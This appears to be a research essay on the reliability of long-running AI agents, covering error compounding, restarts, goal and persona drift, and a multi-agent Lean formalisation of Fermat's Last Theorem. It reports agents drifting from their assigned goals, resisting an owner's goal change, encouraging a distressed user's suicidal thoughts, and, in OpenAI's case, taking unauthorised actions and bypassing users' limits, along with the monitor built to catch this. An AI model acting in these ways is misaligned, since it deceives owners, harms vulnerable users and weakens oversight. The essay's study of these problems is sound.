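chance of success = 0.5 to the power of (task length / 50% horizon)^κ

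The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and declines when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. The models' values correspond to ratios between 0.15 and 0.28.

But the same curve can arise when the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Across the whole set, its 50% horizon is 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate seems to decline only because the agent rarely completes long tasks of the harder kind, so its successes on long tasks are mostly of the easier kind. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's are compatible with a falling, constant or even rising failure rate within each task.

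Zhao compares repeated runs of shorter tasks with single runs of longer ones. If the failure rate is constant within a task, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as in one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. The five frontier models in METR's first data release succeeded in both shorter runs more often than this predicts. This could mean that the failure rate rises during a task, or that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty. The result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's newer task suite it changes with how METR obtained the human times. Nobody yet knows whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it goes on. Finding out would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

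### Task length is not running time

METR says that a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent with a one-hour horizon might still run for years. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A help desk that answers short, unrelated questions works the same way, so one bad answer needn't affect the next.

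A horizon measurement also counts every failure to finish a task the same way, whether or not it does lasting harm. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's caveats that its original tasks can all be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. We can therefore infer little from an agent's score about how often it would do something irreversible.

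The longest horizon estimates are the least certain. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

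METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are provisional because Faisal is relaying another outlet's account. If 40 hours is the 50% horizon, Ord's half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

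The models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Agents in open-ended jobs also have to make such judgements, and they will have no test suite to check them against.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) examines the strictest case of the compounding argument, in which no errors are allowed. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, reasoning models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

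The researchers' system, MAKER, works as follows for each move:

1. It starts several fresh model calls. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts the remaining answers as votes and continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. The winning position goes to the next round of calls.

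If an answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right one wins by a margin of k with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and the margin is three, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. If it gets one in 100 wrong, the same margin lets through about one wrong move in a million, which leaves a 34% chance of a perfect solution. A margin of four raises that chance to 99%. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

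The fresh calls explain part of this success. No call sees earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning can't start. The errors were also nearly independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs never made a mistake on the same move. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped keep the errors independent, because those answers were often wrong on the same moves. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

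The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, the position contains everything the next call needs, and every move has one right answer, which software can compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve it, but their aim was to test reliability. They distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and say it is not yet clear which important problems can be broken into such small steps. A shop agent could probably use voting to copy prices into a database, but it would have more trouble using it to decide whether to open a second shop, because sensible answers differ and none of them is easy to check.

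For very long runs, the most encouraging result is that the required voting margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If one answer in 100 is wrong, for example, each extra vote of margin makes the expected error-free run about 99 times longer.

### Adding repair to the model

Most jobs don't require perfection. An agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and tries again. An unattended run ends when the system hits a fatal error, meaning one it can't repair by itself.

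Suppose 1% of an agent's steps go wrong and one error in 100 is fatal. The chance of a fatal error at each step is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the agent lasts 10,000 steps on average. At one step a minute, that is just under a week. If every error were fatal, as in the original argument, the same agent would last 100 minutes on average.

At one step a minute, an agent takes 525,600 steps in a year. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the fatal rate q has to satisfy (1 − q)^525,600 = 0.9, which gives about 2 fatal errors per 10 million steps. The agent could still make an error on 1% of its steps, or over 5,000 in the year, if only about one in 50,000 errors were fatal. The table shows the chance of surviving at different fatal rates, with the same step rate.

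| Fatal errors per step | Mean life | One week | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.9 days | 36% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69 days | 90% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.9 years | 99% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 2 in 10 million | 9.5 years | 99.8% | 90% | 35% |

An agent whose rate of fatal errors is 50 times too high would still complete a week-long trial nine times out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 2 per 10 million steps, an operator would need about 15 million steps without a fatal error, which would take one agent 28 years. A thousand copies could run that many steps in ten days, but the test would miss any rise in the rate after the first month.

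Repairable errors can also become dangerous if repair is slow. An agent that takes one step a minute and makes an error on 1% of its steps makes about 14 errors a day. If finding and fixing each one takes a day on average, about 14 are outstanding at any time. If each error also causes an average of half a new error before it is fixed, perhaps because the agent builds on a wrong figure, the number outstanding settles at about 29. If each error causes more than one new error on average before it is fixed, the backlog grows without limit. Fast detection can therefore matter as much as a low error rate.

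### Why a constant fatal rate rules out running forever

If every step carries the same nonzero chance of a fatal error, the chance of surviving n steps shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even the agent with a 90% chance of lasting a year has only about one chance in 37,000 of lasting a century. Better models and more careful checks can make the system last longer, but they can't keep it running indefinitely unless the chance of a fatal error keeps falling or something restores the system after a failure.

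The rate also has to fall fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a fatal error in its first year and the chance halves every year after that. It then has an 81% chance of never having one. If the chance instead falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its first-year value, and so on, the agent has a 59% chance of reaching its hundredth year but will certainly fail eventually.

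The declining failure rates in Hamilton's curves don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours attempts a task that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. With a constant failure rate, its chance of success is less than one in a thousand trillion. With κ at 0.6, the most favourable value Hamilton found for leading models, the chance rises to 0.07%, but it still goes to zero as the task gets longer.

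MAKER could meet the condition in principle, on a task where its assumptions hold, by increasing the voting margin as the run continued. In most real work, restoring the agent after it fails is more realistic. If an agent fails once a week on average and a supervising program takes ten minutes to restore it, the agent works 99.9% of the time. If one in 1,000 attempts to restore the agent fails, the combined system runs for an average of about 19 years before a failure it cannot recover from.

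### What lowers the fatal rate

A verifier checks an agent's work independently of the agent's own judgement. If it stops 99% of otherwise fatal mistakes, the mean life of the agent in the first row of the table rises from a week to nearly two years, matching the third row. A proof checker, such as the one used in formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, comes close to an ideal verifier because it rejects every invalid step. Ordinary software tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many reported successes on SWE-bench, a test of programming agents, reflect weak tests or leaked answers instead of real repairs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, but that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback.

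Checkpoints are saved copies of the system's state. If the system saves one every hour, a crash loses half an hour of work on average. Checkpoints can undo an error only if a copy from before the error still exists. If an agent corrupts a customer list on Monday and notices on Thursday, it can't recover the list from checkpoints that the harness deletes after a day. Keeping some copies for much longer solves this, but the agent must then redo all the work since the copy was saved or merge it into the restored version.

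Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo an email or a bank transfer, so the agent's actions should be reversible where possible. The harness can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, hold outgoing messages for an hour so a verifier has time to act, or limit each payment to an amount the operator can afford to lose. Some useful actions will always be irreversible, and operators can focus most of their checking on those.

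Supervising software can then deal with crashes. It checks for a regular signal from the agent, and if the signal stops, it ends the process and starts a new one from the last good checkpoint. The supervisor should be kept simple because each added function is another way for it to fail, and there may be no other software monitoring it. A restart also clears mistakes from the context. In the running-sum task, non-reasoning models did better when their context held only the most recent turns.

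However, a program that only checks whether an agent is still running won't detect one that is busy doing the wrong thing, as happens in the meltdowns researchers have seen in simulated businesses. A new session may also read the same false note and repeat the mistake. Whether frequent restarts help depends partly on how the failure rate changes during a task, which Zhao's analysis leaves open. If the rate rises, a restart lowers it, but if it falls, each restart returns the agent to the riskier early period.

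### When copies share the same mistake

Running several copies of a system and taking a majority vote works well if the copies fail independently. If each of three copies is wrong on 1% of steps, at least two are wrong on the same step only 0.03% of the time. But suppose a tenth of each copy's errors have a cause that affects every copy, such as an ambiguous instruction or a gap in the training data. All the copies then make the same mistake on 0.1% of steps, so the vote is wrong at least that often, however many copies there are.

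METR's data suggest that runs of the same model share many failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that, across all of METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running more copies of GPT-5 might complete the tasks with mixed results, but it would do little for the third that GPT-5 always failed.

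Voting can even make errors more likely, and a larger margin then makes them more likely still. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, MAKER's rule picks the right answer 23% of the time with a margin of three and less than 2% of the time with a margin of ten.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped very little on the running sum. A likely reason is that every vote was based on the same history, including its mistakes, whereas MAKER's calls started from a clean position. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes and using different models so that errors are less alike. Different models may still share mistakes if they were trained on similar text. A calculator, a database constraint or a bank's own record of a payment fails for different reasons than a language model does, so adding one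 such check can be more useful than adding many more copies of the model.

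## Drift in goals, rules and behaviour over long runs

Drift is an unrequested change in an agent's goals, rule-following, beliefs or style over a run. An agent can go a year without a fatal error and still end up doing a different job from the one its owner gave it. Each step may look right by itself, so a verifier that checks single steps can miss the change.

### Four kinds of drift

An agent that runs a small grocery could drift in four ways:

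- Goal: the owner asked for a profit, and the agent spends weeks attracting customers as a way to earn one. Eventually it tries to attract customers even when this loses money.
- Rules: it still pursues a profit, but begins to order from suppliers the owner has ruled out.
- Beliefs: its notes state that customers don't buy fish, although fish sold badly only in the week the fridge broke.
- Persona or style: its emails become curt, or it ends every message with the same slogan.

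An agent with a false belief about fish may be following its goal and rules faithfully, so repeating them won't help. Someone has to correct the note that contains the false belief. One kind of drift can also cause another. If the agent's notes wrongly record that the owner has approved a supplier, the agent will break a rule while appearing to obey it. Rules can also disappear suddenly when compaction leaves them out of a summary.

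An agent's beliefs can drift when it keeps rewriting its own notes. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that stores its working methods may also reinforce a poor one. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiment.

One mechanism they include lets a note lose weight the longer it goes unused:

weight = e^(−(time since last use / scale)^shape)

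With a scale of 30 days and a shape of 1, a note keeps 37% of its weight after 30 unused days. The grocery's agent reads the false note about fish whenever it plans an order, so that note never fades. A rule about product recalls, however, might go unused for a year and keep only about 0.0005% of its weight. An operator would have to exempt rules from the decay and check frequently used notes in some other way.

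### When a change is legitimate

Suppose the owner asked for "a profitable neighbourhood grocery". Vegetables sell badly for two months, so the agent replaces them with crisps. Phone chargers then sell better than crisps, and by autumn the shop is a profitable electronics kiosk. Every change was a sensible response to the sales figures. The agent has adapted well if the owner mainly wanted a profit, but it has drifted if the owner wanted people on the street to have somewhere to buy food, and the owner asked for both without saying which mattered more.

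The surest test is to ask the owner, but that requires a person. An operator could also give a fresh copy of the agent the original instruction and the sales figures, without the record of earlier decisions. If the copy also chooses chargers, the sales figures probably explain the change, although both may share a tendency to put profit first. If the copy tries cheaper vegetables first, the agent's own history probably contributed to the change.

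The comparison also has to include the original instruction. An owner who compares each week's stock only with the previous week's might approve every step from vegetables to chargers without noticing that the shop is no longer a grocery.

### Controlled tests of goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the shares that suited one goal didn't suit the other. Each step represented three months, and the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell. Over 30 steps it also received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages pushed it towards the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

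The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that the agent put into the right companies fell below the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The researchers tested four models with 20 runs per setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Adding to the prompt that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

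In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 such steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it kept a few shares it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones. The grocery agent might similarly stop placing orders with a forbidden supplier but fail to cancel a standing order.

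To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction explained little. When they replaced the agent's own earlier answers with random strings, drift increased with the number of such answers. They conclude that agents tend to continue the patterns in their record, but call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they are right, an instruction can remain effective from very far back in an unbounded context, but the context also accumulates examples of whatever the agent has done since, and these could lead it away from the instruction.

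### Drift that a new model inherits

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models and 10 runs per setting. Under the same kind of pressure and with a strongly worded goal, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted.

The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, adopted GPT-4o mini's behaviour and generally moved further from the goal over the next 10 steps. Models that reason in writing before they act resisted better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In the version with a 32-step temporary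 goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently after taking over. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings.

In an endless run, an operator will replace outdated models several times over the years, and each new model will probably read records that the previous one left. A better model may then inherit the old one's drift along with its knowledge.

Some of the measured drift was arguably a fair reading of an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini sold its old holdings only when the prompt said that the goal applied to them. The clearer wording made little difference for the other models.

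An agent can also be too stable, keeping its old goal after its owner has changed it. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models, were much better at switching. An owner who wants to turn the grocery into a bakery needs an agent that changes its goal when the owner does, but not under pressure from anyone else.

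A low drift score does not always mean good behaviour. In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, and deaths among critical patients created pressure to abandon it. Treating the sickest people first therefore counted as drift. The effect of inherited records also depended heavily on the setting, so results from the fund simulation may not carry over to a shop or a help desk.

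All these runs are short by the standards of endless operation. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 100,000 tokens in 33 minutes.

### Persona drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona by asking three open models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text, and averaged them for each character. These averages varied most along an axis from theatrical characters to consultants and reviewers. The models' ordinary assistant persona lay near the consultants' end.

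The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation in the ordinary persona minus the average across the other characters. A model's position along this axis shows how far it has moved from its ordinary persona. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. With a stronger push, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

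The position also shifted during conversations without any such push. Coding and practical questions kept the models near their usual persona, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own inner workings, moved them away from it. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

A programming agent may therefore face less persona drift than one that spends months answering unhappy customers. An agent that keeps a diary about its own condition might itself write the kind of text that causes drift. But the experiments used conversations with models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the leading agents of late 2026.

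Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. Whenever the model's position along the axis leaves its normal range, the software moves it back to the edge of that range. This reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable, and it prevented the outcome in the conversation about suicide. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have. It also limits only the model's persona, so an agent can still pursue the wrong goal while sounding like a normal assistant.

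### Does drift keep growing?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) predicts that drift accelerates. Its stability index combines 12 measures, including how similar an agent's answers are over time and how it chooses tools, and compares them with the agent's first 20 interactions. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The index falls faster as the run continues, by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between the 300th and the 400th. Tasks succeed 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones.

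All these figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, not from observing deployed agents. The simulation also determined which answers counted as correct. The results show what follows from his assumptions, and real agents may behave quite differently. The same applies to the 81.5% reduction in drift that he projects from combining three remedies. His index would also penalise some improvements. If the grocery agent found a better way to compare suppliers after a month, its tool use would change and its stability score would fall.

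Whether drift grows or levels off depends on whether anything pulls the agent back. A simple model describes both cases:

next deviation = (1 − k) × deviation + push + noise

The deviation is how far the agent is from what its owner asked for. The push is whatever moves the agent in the same direction at every step, such as customers who keep asking for discounts. Noise is random variation. The pull, k, is the fraction of the deviation that the agent corrects at each step, perhaps by rereading its instructions.

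The deviation settles near push/k, with some variation from the noise. If k is 0.1 and the push is 0.02, it settles near 0.2, because the pull then removes a tenth of 0.2 at each step, which is as much as the push adds. Doubling k or halving the push halves this level. If k is zero, the push adds up without limit. Even with no push, the noise then makes the agent's typical distance from the goal grow with the square root of the number of steps.

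In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off. They asked models to rewrite a passage in exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while later requests pushed for a chattier style. They measured how much each model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The difference fluctuated over eight turns but didn't keep growing.

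They then estimated the pull and the level for each model, with and without reminders of the original task. In the table, k is their fitted slope with the sign reversed.

| Model | k, no reminders | Level, no reminders | k, with reminders | Level, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.05 | 14.8 | 1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.43 | 20.4 | 2.44 | 17.6 |

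A k near 1 means that the next deviation hardly depends on the current one, so on this evidence deviations didn't accumulate. That is encouraging, but eight turns provide only seven changes for estimating k, and in a series that short the usual calculation tends to show a pull towards a stable level even when there is none. One estimate, a k of 2.44, also contradicts the idea of a stable level, because a deviation of 1 above the level would lead to one of 1.44 below it, then 2.07 above it, and the swings would keep growing. Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent improvement from reminders, but the estimated level for the 70-billion-parameter model rose with reminders.

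They present their model as a way of interpreting the data and don't claim that it holds for all language models. Even if drift levels off, it may do so at an unacceptable level. For example, a grocery agent could settle into breaking one rule in five.

### Telling the two cases apart over months

A pull too weak to show up in a short test can make a large difference later. Suppose the push is 0.001 per step. After 100 steps, the deviation is 0.1 if the pull, k, is zero and 0.0995 if k is 0.0001. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day, the deviation would reach 365 after a year without the pull, but would level off at 10 with it.

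A model's tendency to return to its instructed behaviour can also weaken during a run. In the eight-turn rewriting task, the original instructions were always nearby in the context. In a run of several months, compaction may remove a rule, and a model that has been steady for weeks then no longer has that rule to correct itself against.

To find out whether anything pulls agents back toward their original instructions, an operator could run many copies on the same job for months and compare each copy's behaviour with those instructions every week. Without a pull, the copies would keep spreading apart. If noise typically moves an agent by 0.1 per step, its typical distance from the instructions is 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 10,000. If a pull removes a tenth of that distance at each step (k = 0.1), the typical distance levels off at about 0.23. A single copy wouldn't be enough, because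 its path could reflect either a steady push or chance. The operator should also test saved copies rather than the running agents, since asking an agent about its goal may remind it of that goal.

A faster method is to move an agent away from its goal deliberately and see whether it returns. The takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues did this on a small scale. GPT-5.1 returned to the goal, whereas Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away. The tendency to return therefore seems to differ between models. In some models, enough bad examples in the record may even move the agent further from its goal, so it could be steady for months and then fail to recover from one unusual week.

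### Four radio stations

The longest record of persona and style drift comes from a public experiment by the start-up Andon Labs. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes stations run by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Each had the same prompt and $20, and could buy songs, plan programmes, search the web and answer listeners. *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, summarises the first five months.

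Gemini's station began with warm comments in the style of a classic rock host. After about four days, it began pairing historical tragedies with ironically chosen songs. On 6 January it first used the phrase "Stay in the manifest". Four days later it used the phrase 80 times a day, and by the end of the month 229 times a day. From February, the phrase appeared in about 99% of its commentary for 84 days in a row.

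GPT's station developed no such loop. According to Bug, it had the most varied language of the four and mentioned real political figures and institutions an average of 1.3 times a day, while each of the others had days with more than a hundred mentions. Grok's station produced 5,404 messages in one week, but only 3% reached listeners as speech. The rest were searches, attempts to buy songs, balance checks and other internal work.

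Claude's station changed abruptly. On 8 January, Claude searched for news about a killing and US immigration enforcement. Its use of the word "accountability" then rose from 21 times a day to 6,383. The next day it spent its remaining $37.50 on protest songs. This looks more like a lasting reaction to one event than a gradual build-up of small changes.

In terms of the simple model, the drift in Gemini's station levelled off. Its behaviour stayed remarkably stable for 84 days, but few listeners would want a station that behaved that way. This could be because the model tends to continue patterns in the record, and each repetition gives it another example to copy. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation, for instance by clearing the record halfway through.

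The evidence is also limited because each family of models had only one station, so nobody can tell whether a second Gemini station would have fallen into a loop too, or a second GPT station would have avoided one. The experiment had no control station with regular resets or a human editor. Some differences over time may come from a switch of model, because Bug lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the host of Claude's station but reports that the smaller Haiku 4.5 was running it in March. Sources also disagree about how long the stations ran, and The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* gives a figure one month higher.

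In the prompt, Andon Labs also told each station to develop its own radio personality, so some change in style was intended. A human host might adopt a catchphrase too, but the stations had no producer, who would probably object if a host used one in nearly every comment for 12 weeks.

### Restating the goal

A reminder may strengthen the pull back towards a goal or offset part of the push away from it. In simulated conversations with shops and airlines, Dongre and colleagues had three models play customers and reminded them of their goals at the fourth and seventh turns. The difference from the reference model fell by 6–12%. Another model rated how well they kept to their goals, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4, which still left a lot of room for drift.

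In the takeover experiments, the goal was in the system prompt the whole time, and several models identified it correctly but failed to act on it. Agents often neglected old holdings, so a reminder that also tells them to review existing holdings, standing orders and open contracts might work better than one that only repeats the goal. But adding text can also hurt performance. In Serval's ledger experiment, repeating the rules before every record made a small model worse at spotting duplicates.

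Developers can also try to fix the problem through training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took actions its users hadn't authorised, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. Training to improve this retention produced a model that kept to its users' intentions for longer.

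The finding comes from real use and supports the idea that developers can strengthen the pull. But OpenAI gives no figures for how much worse the models became, how long the runs were or how much the training helped. A model that stays on course for longer may still drift in a run with no planned end.

### Resets

If agents copy their own record, clearing that record should reduce drift. A fresh session that starts from the original instructions doesn't contain the earlier repetitions of a slogan or the months of decisions that led from vegetables to chargers.

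However, the agent's surroundings also show the effects of its drift. A new session that finds shelves full of phone chargers and 20 open orders for more may reasonably conclude that it runs an electronics shop, and its notes will probably support this. To correct the drift, the harness has to give the new session the owner's original instructions and specify that they take priority over what it finds.

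A complete reset would also erase good adaptations, such as learning that customers want bread before 7 a.m. One solution is to keep a separate list of changes the owner has approved, which each new session reads along with the original instructions. The agent can then question any departure from the instructions that isn't on the list. This only works if the agent can't add to the list itself.

### Outside review of whole runs

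A series of acceptable steps can add up to something the owner would not have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole run, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits, and can pause the session and alert the user. The company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the replays didn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and OpenAI reported no figures. After several weeks of renewed use, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

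In an endless run, a monitor has the same memory problem as the agent. Once the run outgrows the monitor's context window, the monitor has to rely on samples or summaries, which may leave out the rule that the agent has started to break. It should therefore keep its own copy of the original instructions. If it instead learns what is normal from the agent's recent behaviour, it may treat the drift as normal.

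A program might catch some problems without understanding the work. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose measuring how much each message still influences the reply to it, using only the raw messages. When they replaced messages with others from different turns, the measured influence fell by about 87–92%, so the measure reacts to a broken connection. They haven't yet shown that it can detect drift in a working system. They also note that a system can score as coherent while doing the wrong task, so the measure might miss the grocery's change into a kiosk.

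When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, a person reviews it and decides whether it should continue. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If nobody is there to review the session, each false alarm ends the run. To operate without people, an operator would need software to decide whether to resume, and that software would have to predict what the owner would have said about the chargers.

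## Runs of days to weeks on tasks that have an end

Drift is easiest to prevent when a program can check each step and list what remains. Formal mathematics comes close to this, and it has produced the best-documented autonomous run of more than a week.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean, whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. A formal proof has to include the obvious steps that proofs for human readers skip and the earlier work that they only cite. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024.

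Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents became the first to formalize the theorem's proof. They started in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and finished at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. Anthropic says "dozens" of agents produced about six billion tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

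At 50 tokens a second, one agent would need 3.8 years to write six billion tokens, which would fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. The average per theorem, including reviews and dead ends, was about 203,000 tokens, or 68 minutes of writing, so the typical piece of work was small enough for one agent with one context window. Some theorems took far more, and one proof ran to 7,300 lines.

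### A graph as the project's memory

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform the team used next.

That platform is Prove2Me. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain, it stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs, on what the agents call a card. Work proceeds like this:

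1. An agent posts a statement in Lean with a description in ordinary language, so that others can search for it. Once published, the statement can't change.
2. If the theorem is too hard to prove directly, an agent submits a sketch, which proves it from other statements that may still be unproved. These become its children in the graph.
3. Agents choose open statements and try to prove them. The platform accepts a proof only if it matches the statement exactly and contains no gaps or new axioms. An agent can also submit a disproof.
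4. When all the children of a sketch have proofs, the platform marks the parent as proved, and this can set off the same change further up.

An agent with an empty context can therefore start from a card and the statements it depends on, without knowing how anyone proved them. The wording of those statements doesn't change as it would in a chain of summaries. A program checks each entry, so wrongly recording a statement as "proved" is much harder than writing a false "server down" in an ordinary notes file.

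The successful run had a new harness as well as the platform, and the failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore goes further than the evidence when it calls the platform the only variable between failure and success. Nobody has reported repeating the run without the graph.

The graph didn't record everything, either. Besides the theorems on cards, the proof files contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas that other files can't use. About two in five theorem statements in those files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 of them. This duplication is merely wasteful in a finished proof, but it would repeatedly create extra work for a system that had to keep extending and repairing the same files for years.

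### How agents and software caught errors

The kernel rejects invalid steps, but it can't stop an agent from spending days on a false statement. So other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. At 10:10 a.m. on day 9, an agent found a false statement. The agents corrected it and by 12:54 p.m. had proved the whole branch that depended on it.

Reviewers made mistakes too. On the last day, one of them passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. About an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent objected to a different lemma. The reviewer of that lemma rechecked the argument, found that it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation, and decided to post a correction. The kernel would have blocked any proof of these lemmas, so the reviews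 mainly saved time, but in a job without a kernel no later check would have caught the errors.

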